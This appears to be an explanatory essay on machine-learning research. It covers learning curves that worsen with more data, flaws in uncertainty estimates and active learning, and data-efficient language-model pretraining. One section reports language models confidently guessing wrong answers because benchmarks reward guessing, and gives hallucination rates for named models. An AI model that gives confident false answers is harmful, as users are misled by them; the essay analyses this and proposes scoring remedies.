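A larger training set can even leave a classifier less accurate than a coin toss. *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes a construction by Ben-David and colleagues in which linear classifiers end up wrong nearly all the time when they minimise any of a broad family of substitutes for the error rate. It also describes an experiment in which a decision-tree learner's test error rose with the number of examples. The outcome depended on whether an even or odd number of yes-or-no inputs were "yes". The experimenters blamed the learner's greedy search, which looks for the best single split at each step and so does not really minimise the error of the whole tree.

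Regularisation does not prevent dipping. In the four-position problem, a ridge penalty flattens the line, but the line still crosses zero at position 0, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. A penalty reduces the effect of random variation in the training sample, but dipping persists even with enough data to remove that variation. The remedies are a richer class of models or a training objective closer to the measure used to judge the predictions.

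A few curves fit neither pattern. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) gives examples in which the learner minimises the same loss on which it is scored, yet the expected loss rises for a while before it falls again. Because the two losses match, this is not dipping. The ratio of examples to variables does not explain the rise either, since it can begin at any sample size. *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves* traces one such rise to growing variance, caused by a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the data. Adding a penalty can make such curves worse.

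### Why Good's theorem does not prevent this

Good's theorem concerns what an ideal agent expects, averaged over everything it considers possible, whereas a learning curve describes a single real problem. Loog and Viering illustrate the difference with a coin of unknown bias, for which a Bayesian learner at first predicts heads with 50% probability. If the coin happens to be fair, that prediction is already the best possible, with a log loss of 1 bit. After one toss the learner predicts 2/3 for the side that came up, and its expected loss rises to 1.08 bits. The loss reaches 1.10 bits after two tosses, then falls back towards 1. Averaged over all the coins the learner thought possible, however, the first toss lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.92, which is consistent with the theorem.

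Plain least squares is not such an agent, because it has no prior and so treats a weight of 1,000 as no less plausible than a weight of 1. A Bayesian whose prior for each weight is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{S/d}$, would make the same predictions as ridge regression with $\lambda=d\sigma^2/S$. The best penalty therefore makes the learner behave like Good's agent. The proof by Nakkiran and colleagues also holds for each set of true weights separately, while Good's theorem covers only the average over them.

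The dipping classifier also differs from the agent in Good's theorem. The agent evaluates its acts by the utility it cares about, but the classifier is fitted to minimize squared error and then judged by how many mistakes it makes. The classifier is also refitted to all the data each time, so it can't ignore new evidence, and Good's proof depends on having that option.

Several methods can keep extra data from making predictions worse. Loog and Viering describe one that uses held-out examples to compare the model trained on more data with the best earlier one, and switches only if the new model is significantly better. With high probability, the error rate then never rises, but the learner may improve more slowly because it needs evidence before each switch. Researchers later proved that any classification learner can be converted into one whose expected error rate never rises. As of 2022,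 it was not known whether the same is possible for regression.

Li, Zhang and Li (2025) prove in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* that, for broad classes of learners, a theoretical upper limit on the error falls steadily as the sample size grows. This is weaker than a guarantee about the error itself, which can still rise while staying below the limit.

### How often it happens

All of these examples are artificial, and many practitioners have dismissed them for that reason. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) called badly behaved curves an exception, based on the evidence then available. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) re-examined the question with much higher-resolution data, the Learning Curves Database 1.1, which contains curves for 28 learners on 265 classification datasets, nearly all of them tabular. Training sets start at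 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time, and each point on a curve is an average over 25 random splits of the data.

They called a curve *ill-behaved* if it failed either of two requirements. The error must never rise, and each further example must help less than the one before. For the first requirement, their test works as follows:

1. Find the two training-set sizes between which the average error rises most.
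2. Compare the errors at those two sizes, split by split, with a paired t-test.
3. Count the rise only if it is significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of pairs of sizes that could have been picked.

The correction is severe, so the test probably misses many small rises. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved. Some of these only broke the rule of diminishing returns, for example by improving suddenly after a plateau. The error rose significantly in about 10% of the curves. When Yan and colleagues applied the same tests to the older version of the database, which had a quarter as many training-set sizes, they found 8% ill-behaved, so the earlier results looked better partly because the measurements were coarse. The final version of *LCDB 1.1* adds newer learners for tables, such as CatBoost and TabPFN, and reports that about 15% of curves are ill-behaved.

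The average hides very large differences between learners:

| Learner | Ill-behaved | Error rose | Ill-behaved after standardising inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 21.1% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 58.1% | 47.9% | 42.6% |

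Tree-based methods, including gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, were the best behaved overall. The error of linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the least-squares classifier from 1989, peaked where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of variables, as the theory predicts. Most of the learning curves for the sigmoid support vector machine, which draws curved boundaries, dipped, and Yan and colleagues do not know why.

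The multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, did worse at certain training-set sizes because the software trained it on small batches. At those sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted the training. Standardising the inputs to the same mean and spread removed these peaks in error.

Such rescaling rarely helped other learners. Across the full collection, standardising lowered the ill-behaved share from 14.4% to 11.8%, and scaling every input to between 0 and 1 lowered it only to 14.2%. The ridge classifier was an exception. Its share fell from 17.0% to 4.2% with 0-to-1 scaling, probably because smaller inputs need larger weights, which makes a fixed penalty stronger. Rescaling made the problem worse for nearest-centroid classifiers.

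The value of more data is also harder to forecast when error rises along part of the learning curve. Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law to each curve, and its typical squared misfit was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for those that did not. They measured this misfit on the points used for fitting, and a formula that fits those points badly is a poor guide to the rest of the curve.

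These figures describe learners run with their software's default settings, mostly on small or medium-sized tables. Nobody tuned the penalties, so the ridge classifier's peaks do not contradict the theorem about the best penalty. Some apparent dips might recover with training sets larger than those tested, and a statistically significant rise can still be small. The database is good evidence that more data can hurt outside invented problems, and that the choice of learner matters more than rescaling. It is much weaker evidence about carefully tuned models.

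### Large neural networks

The published learning curves for large networks mostly fall smoothly. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes their error as falling as a power law in the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation, with stable exponents over five to six orders of magnitude. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) had called such conclusions premature.

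Yan and colleagues note that these curves have few points along the data axis because large training runs are expensive. A narrow peak can fall between those points. Someone who tested the 1,000-variable regression only at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples would record errors of 0.52, 0.02 and 0.011, and would miss that the error has no upper limit at 1,000 examples.

Peaks do occur in neural networks. Nakkiran cites experiments from 2019 in which training a fixed network on more data made it worse. The risk arises when the network can only just fit all its training examples. A language model that reads each piece of text about once is normally far from fitting its data exactly, which may be one reason its curves look smooth. But Nakkiran and colleagues listed as an open question why large networks usually keep improving with more data even without carefully tuned regularisation.

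Dipping should be less of a concern when one measures log loss, because language models are trained to minimise it. Users usually care about another measure, such as how often answers are correct. That measure differs from the training objective, so a smooth decline in log loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in correct answers.

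## Why measured uncertainty can mislead about the value of data

Measuring a learning curve requires collecting the data first, so many systems instead estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty to decide where more examples would help. A high estimate is supposed to mark cases the model could still learn from, and a low one cases where more labels would be wasted. But nobody can compute the true epistemic uncertainty of an ordinary neural network, so these systems rely on substitutes that can be very inaccurate.

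### How systems estimate uncertainty

The best-known substitute is the disagreement within a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, using the entropy formula from the coin example. If one network gives a label a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the disagreement is 0.368 nats. If both networks had given the label 50%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

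For numerical outcomes, each network usually predicts a mean and a variance. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted means.

Approximate Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible weights. *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random units each time a single network makes a prediction, and measures how much repeated predictions vary. The *Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. *Variational inference* trains a simple distribution over the weights directly. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws samples from something closer to the exact posterior, but takes more computation. *Evidential regression* trains one network to output a distribution over the possible means and variances of the outcome, without sampling. The spread of that distribution is the estimate of epistemic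 uncertainty.

Active learning uses these scores to spend a labelling budget:

1. Label a small random set of cases and train a model on them.
2. Score every unlabelled case with the model's uncertainty.
3. Have people label the cases with the highest scores.
4. Retrain and repeat until the budget runs out.

### Ensembles that agree on an open question

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, in which a label at $X=1$ differs from the hidden bit 10% of the time. The problem's epistemic term is 0.368 nats regardless of the number of examples at $X=0$. The ensembles' disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

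Young's theorem about this collapse concerns networks that learn from many simulated versions of a problem. In each version the hidden bit is new, and the network must predict a label at $X=1$ from examples at $X=0$, which are uninformative. Answering 50% every time therefore gives the lowest average log loss, 0.693 nats, compared with 1.20 for always answering 90%. With enough training, all the networks learn to answer 50%, and their disagreement vanishes. An ensemble split evenly between answers of 90% and 10% would have measured the epistemic term correctly, but training removes that split. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because half the labels at $X=1$ are 1.

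The theorem requires that the networks can represent the best possible prediction, that this prediction is unique, and that training gets arbitrarily close to it from almost any starting point. Networks trained on large numbers of simulated datasets, such as the table learner TabPFN, may nearly meet these conditions. An ordinary deep ensemble does not, because its networks all learn from one fixed dataset. If every example in that dataset lies at $X=0$, the training loss does not depend on the predictions at $X=1$, so training does not push them towards 50%.

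Young's other result is closer to this situation. It concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, no noise, and training by small steps until the fit is exact. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, with inputs 1 and 0 and outcome 1. Training moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its random starting value. For a new case with inputs 1 and 1, the prediction is 1 plus that starting value. With the same data and problem, raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.1 to 1 raises the variance across the ensemble from 0.01 to 1.

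In general, with starting weights of standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's variance for a new case $x_\star$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $Px_\star$ is the part of the new inputs that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. In the small example with $\tau=0.5$, the correct variance is 0.25, so one ensemble's estimate is 25 times too low and the other's is four times too high. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models. It matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9% as $\alpha$ varied by a factor of several hundred.

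Practical ensembles do not fully meet these assumptions. Their networks are nonlinear, their data are noisy, and engineers often stop training early or penalise large weights. A penalty would slowly shrink the untouched weight in the example to zero in every network, removing the disagreement. Young expects ordinary ensembles to fall somewhere between the two results. Neither theorem gives the size of these ensembles' error, but both give good reason not to treat an ensemble's measured uncertainty as an amount of missing information.

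Despite the linear result, ensembles can still be useful for active learning. The ensemble's variance differs from the correct variance by the same factor for every new case, so the ensemble still ranks the cases correctly, provided the true weights are spread evenly in all directions. It can therefore be used to choose which case to label next, even when it cannot be used to judge whether any label is worth paying for. Young also notes earlier work showing that an ensemble can sample from the correct posterior if its starting weights come from the right prior and training keeps the networks anchored to them.

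### Bias that looks like noise

Even an ensemble with well-chosen starting weights can miss errors that all its members share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, tested eight methods on a simulated problem with one input between 0 and 1:

$$y=\sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $x^2$. Left of 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. Further right it is smooth, and the noise grows until its standard deviation reaches 1. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

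The deep ensemble did nearly the opposite on the left. Its networks smoothed over the waves, agreed with one another, and attributed the resulting misses to noise. A network that predicts both a mean and a variance learns a variance that matches its typical squared miss. If $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ the predicted mean and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, the estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is on average

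$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)]=\sigma^2(x)+\left(f(x)-\hat f(x)\right)^2.$$

The straight line fitted to a quadratic curve had the same fault because it could not bend. The networks here were flexible enough to fit the waves, but they missed them because the samples were small and training methods favour smooth functions. Jiménez and colleagues call this error estimation bias, and a larger network would not necessarily remove it.

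An analyst who trusted these estimates would stop collecting data on the left, where the model appears to have learned everything except the noise. Yet more data helped overall, reducing the ensemble's average deviation from the true curve from 0.147 with 100 examples to 0.100 with 500. With 100 examples, its average epistemic variance was only 0.007, a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is little more than half the actual deviation.

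Bias aside, the methods also misjudge how much predictions would vary if one repeated the whole procedure. To measure that variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets of each size and trained 10 networks on each, from different starting weights. Write $D$ for the training set and $\gamma$ for the random choices made in training. The variance of the predictions then splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\operatorname{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\right]}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\right)}_{\text{data}}.$$

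The procedural part is how much networks differ when they learn from the same examples. The data part is how much the average network changes from one training set to another. Their sum is the reference in this table, which gives average epistemic variances:

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
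| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

A deep ensemble misses the uncertainty that comes from having one particular training set, because all its members are trained on the same data. A *bootstrap ensemble* trains each member on a random portion of the examples, which should capture some of that uncertainty, but it can only resample the examples it already has. Laplace approximations and variational inference usually cover only weights close to one good setting and ignore other settings that would fit equally well. In evidential regression, the uncertainty estimate depends largely on a regularisation setting. The estimate rose fourfold as the data increased, although the real variation fell by two-thirds.

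In the results reported by Jiménez and colleagues, the epistemic estimates from variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation all exceeded the reference with 100 examples, the last by a factor of about 100. These results conflict with the paper's statement that all the methods fall below the reference, and with its advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates to those models' failure to learn the curve. Whatever the cause, someone who judged the extra 400 examples by the fall in the Laplace estimate from 4.2 to 0.5 would greatly overrate their effect.

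The same paper also reports an experiment on records of New York taxi trips, in which 1.2 million training trips were split into 100 separate sets and five networks were trained on each. The deep ensemble's estimate fell below the reference for at least 70% of the test trips. The estimate averaged 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 for the reference, of which 0.0096 was procedural. This shortfall was much milder than in the simulation, which was designed to combine a difficult curve with low noise. The simulation is good evidence that bias can be mistaken for noise, but not of how often this happens in practice. The reference measures only variation, so it does not include the bias either.

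### Uncertainty-guided labelling against random labelling

Active learning needs only a useful ranking of cases, so it could work even with badly scaled uncertainty estimates. In the best case, it needs far fewer labels than random labelling. Suppose an outcome switches from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, with no noise. Ten labels at random positions narrow the threshold to an interval about 0.17 wide on average. Always labelling the midpoint of the remaining interval, where the model is most uncertain, halves the interval each time, so ten labels narrow it to about 0.001. Random labelling would need about 2,000 labels to do as well.

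The guarantees are weaker for real problems, which have many inputs, noisy labels and imperfect models. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) proves that an upper bound on the model's uncertainty falls faster with active than with random labelling. But a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, so the theorem does not show that the predictions improve.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared about twenty methods on three datasets: handwritten letters, artificial data with five classes, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The total budgets were 11,000, 1,600 and 10,000 labels. Besides the epistemic and total uncertainty of each method, they tried *margin sampling*, which labels the cases where the two most probable classes are closest together. Margin sampling needs only one ordinary network. The scores are percentages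 of correct test predictions, averaged over all stages of labelling:

| Model and choice of cases | Letters | Artificial data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Single network, margin | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 95.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
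| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 96.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 |

On the artificial data, every ensemble, Bayesian and evidential method did worse than a single network trained on randomly chosen cases, but most of them did better on the other two datasets. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 comes partly from averaging several networks, since an ensemble trained on randomly chosen cases matched a single network that used margin sampling. The remaining lead of nearly three points comes from the choice of cases to label.

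On the artificial data, choosing cases to label by epistemic uncertainty did much worse than choosing them by total uncertainty, which includes noise. It should have done better if epistemic uncertainty were the part that labels remove. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. They also allow that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the idea of using it.

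*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of older and simpler learners. It covers about 4.6 million combinations of 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection strategies, three kinds of model, six batch sizes and many random starting sets. Only margin-based strategies beat random labelling in the overall ranking, and on most datasets the strategies differed by less than 1%. Gonsior and colleagues assigned a score of zero to runs that crashed or took too long, which pushes slow and fragile strategies down the ranking. This penalty is reasonable for someone choosing software, but it understates how well those strategies select cases.

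The study also helps explain why earlier studies contradict each other. In a 2013 study, random labelling beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments, while other studies firmly recommend one form of uncertainty or another. Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of their own runs and found that rankings from fewer than about 2,000 combinations were unstable. The results of two implementations of the same strategy, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%. The random baseline also varies. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites differences of up to 13% between studies that used random labelling on the same dataset with the same settings, which is more than most of the gains such studies report.

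That review names three situations in which active learning tends to lose its advantage: very few initial labels, large batches, and a shift between the training data and the cases of interest. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) gives an example of such a shift. Its models learned to predict a property of chemical compounds from data without fluorine, and their uncertainty estimates were then used to choose which fluorine compounds to add. None of these estimates beat random choice. Rescaling them to match the observed errors made little difference, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

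Other experiments show a benefit from using uncertainty to choose which data to label. In one comparison from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with random labelling, 63.4% with margin sampling and 64.6% with BADGE, which selects cases that are both uncertain and different from one another. BADGE reached 60.5% with half the labelling budget, about what random labelling reached with three-quarters of it, so it needed a third fewer labels. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) also found that the model improved faster and ended up better when uncertainty guided the labelling of sensor data.

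In the same comparison, the figure was 62.8% for BALD, which picks the case whose label is expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters. Young's identity for the value of an observation suggests a weakness in this rule, since a label can be very informative about the parameters and still add nothing to the prediction one cares about.

Overall, the evidence favours margin sampling as a default that takes little compute and often gives a modest gain. It gives little reason to trust an epistemic score more than the gap between the two highest class probabilities. These benchmarks test which cases to label first once the number of labels to buy is fixed, so even a clear win for active learning would not show that a high epistemic score justifies buying more labels.

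### Guessing by language models

A language model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often give a confident wrong answer instead. Part of the argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model can reliably give the date only if its training text contained it.

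A statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good indicates how common such gaps are. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday no longer appears in the text. The next birthday to come up therefore has about a 20% chance of being missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning to show that a model fresh from its initial training will get at least roughly that share of birthday questions wrong, if its probabilities are well calibrated and it always answers.

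More text of the same kind only slowly reduces the share of birthdays that appear only once, because it repeats some of them but also introduces new people whose birthdays appear once. A model could avoid the errors without learning new facts by declining to answer, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining has none. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests therefore reward guessing.

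The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess that is right half the time loses one point on average.

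Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark on a similar principle. The benchmark contains 6,000 factual questions in six domains, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. Its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

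The benchmark separately measures the *hallucination rate*, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

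A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows more. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, whereas MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an undated Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model fails to answer correctly. If one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, it gets about 24% of all questions wrong. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrong on 30% of the rest also gets 24% wrong, although its hallucination rate is about half as high.

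The gap between 59% and 4% also does not measure the effect of training data. The two models come from different companies and differ in their initial training text, their size, their later training, and how long they work on an answer. Each rate also covers a different set of questions, because it counts only those that the model failed. To isolate the effect of data, one would have to train the same model in the same way on different amounts of text, then compare how often it is right and how often it guesses when it is not.

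## Better predictions from the same data

The opposite experiment keeps the text fixed and changes how a model learns from it, so new data cannot explain any improvement. Language model developers have a practical reason to try this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for initial training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

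### Two hundred million tokens

Kim and colleagues trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text, about one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data, and set no limit on computation. They scored the models by log loss, in nats per token, on held-out text from the same source.

The standard ways to use more computation are to train on the same text repeatedly and to enlarge the model. Both improved predictions at first, then made them worse. With too many passes through the text, a model with 300 million parameters overfitted, and its loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the best number of passes for its size.

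The losses below come from models trained on the same text with different methods. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 has the same loss as one that spreads its probability evenly over 30 tokens, one of them correct.

| Recipe | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| Tuned weight decay, one ever-larger model | 3.43 | 30.9 |
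| Average of ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28.2 |
| The same, with members tuned for averaging | 3.27 | 26.3 |
| Average of ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 | 23.8 |

Only the 3.75 is a loss that a real model reached, and the others are limits of fitted curves. The single-model curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four model sizes, and the 3.17 is an extrapolation from other extrapolations. Repeating the single-model runs with different random seeds moved the estimated limit by at most 0.02, but this does not test whether the curves keep their shape beyond the largest models trained.

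Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same losses. It would need 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17 and 2.29 times as much to reach 3.43. Most of the saving does not depend on extrapolating to infinitely large models. The recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five 1.4-billion-parameter models, and 2.09 times as much to match their best single model.

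The gains also carried over to question-answering tests that the team ran only after choosing its recipes. The best ensemble scored 9% better on average than the best model with standard weight decay.

### Weight decay

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight in a network slightly at each training step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 removes 0.01% of a weight per step. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a setting of 3.2, which removes 0.32%. If nothing else changed a weight, it would keep about 90% of its size after 1,000 steps at the usual setting, but only about 4% at the higher one.

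Training keeps reinforcing patterns that appear throughout the text, while strong weight decay mostly erases the quirks of a single document before the model sees that document again. Weight decay works on the same idea as the ridge penalty that removed the spike in error for linear regression. With tuned weight decay, the language models' loss fell steadily as the models grew.

In the four-part decomposition of error, this gain belongs to the optimisation term, which can be negative. The function that best fits the 200 million tokens has not changed and keeps its quirks, but training with strong decay produces a different function, which fits those tokens less closely and predicts new text better.

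Later experiments confirm the effect. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by tuning the training with much stronger decay. They then trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details of the context. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model further, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

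Other changes to training can provide some of the same benefit as weight decay. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied the *batch size*, the number of text sequences the network processes before each weight update. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1 billion tokens of training data, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Small batches make the updates noisier, which probably keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the text. Dividing the documents into new sequences on each pass and changing how the model represents tokens brought the loss down to 2.946. At the best batch size, weight decay needed little further tuning, so one can't simply add up the gains reported for each method.

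### Averaging several models

An ensemble lowers error because its members make partly different mistakes. Suppose the task is to predict a number, and separately trained models share an error of $b$ but scatter around it with variance $v$. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ models is then

$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}.$$

Averaging removes the scatter caused by random starting weights and data order, but not errors that all members share.

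Averaging models' predictions can also lower log loss. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 60% and another gives it 20%, and on the following token the probabilities are swapped. Each model's average loss is 1.06 nats. Averaging their probabilities gives 40% both times, for a loss of 0.92 nats. Kim and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaled the result, which also guarantees a loss no higher than the average of the individual models' losses.

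This guarantee does not explain why several small models can beat one large model. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li about data with several independent clues to the same answer. A single network tends to learn only one clue, because that clue already fits most of the examples. Different networks happen to learn different clues, so their average uses more of them. In the experiment, the average of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

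The models that work best in an ensemble differ from those that work best alone. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay made the members overfit more, but lowered the limit for their average from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging removes many of the quirks that the extra passes introduce. Members can also be too small. Averaging even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models gave an estimated limit above the 3.43 for a single model, as one would expect if the small models shared an approximation error.

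### Distillation

An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one. *Distillation* avoids most of this cost by training one model, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. Train eight 300-million-parameter models on the 200 million tokens.
2. Generate new text from the ensemble, without giving it a prompt.
3. Train a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original and generated text.

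The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the student reached 3.36. The best normally trained model of the student's size had a loss of 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A student can even beat a single teacher of its own size and design. With one 300-million-parameter teacher, the student's loss was about 3.43.

Some versions of distillation also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. After "she poured a cup of", a training document might continue with "tea". That one example doesn't show that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "gravel" was much less likely, but a good teacher's probabilities do. They are therefore a less noisy target than the single word that happened to follow. The teacher learned them from the same 200 million tokens, so they give the student a better summary of the evidence but no new evidence. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a student with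 the same design as its teacher is an implicit ensemble of the two. The evidence that distillation improves predictions is stronger than the evidence for any of these explanations.

### How often to repeat a text

Lovelace and colleagues adapted Chinchilla's scaling law to repeated text by adding a penalty for overfitting. For $N$ parameters, $U$ unique tokens and $R$ extra passes after the first, their full formula is

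$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{\left[U(1+R)\right]^\beta}+P\,R^\delta\left(\frac{N}{U^\gamma}\right)^\kappa.$$

Repeated tokens reduce the third term as if they were new, while the last term grows with each pass. It grows faster for large models and small datasets. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes. They found $\delta$ greater than 1, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

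Their simplest version has a penalty of $PRN/U$, so every extra pass adds the same amount. Another pass helps as long as it lowers the data term by more than that. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best total number of passes:

$$1+R=\left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{PN}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

For an illustration, take 100 million unique tokens, the 2024 re-fit of the Chinchilla constants, and an invented penalty of 0.05 per extra pass. For a model twice as large, the penalty is 0.10:

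| Passes | Data term | Data term plus penalty | Same, model twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 2.40 |

The best number of passes is about eight for the smaller model and five for the larger one.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the full formula by training the model that each of three scaling laws picked for the same text and computing budget. The Chinchilla law treats repeated tokens as new. The second law, from 2023, gives repeated tokens diminishing value but never lets them do harm. These are the resulting perplexities, with each model's parameters and passes:

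| Unique tokens and operations | Chinchilla law | 2023 law | Law with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, $5\times10^{18}$ | 25.31 (280 million, 12) | 23.91 (500 million, 7) | 22.90 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million, $1\times10^{19}$ | 18.95 (390 million, 8) | 18.65 (550 million, 6) | 18.48 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million, $2\times10^{19}$ | 20.44 (700 million, 10) | 19.34 (950 million, 7) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3) |

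With 500 million tokens, doubling the computation worsened the perplexity of the model chosen using the Chinchilla law from 18.95 to 20.44. The same doubling improved the model chosen using the law with the penalty. This is good evidence that the law with the penalty leads to better choices than the two older laws on small collections of text, but not that it finds the best possible model.

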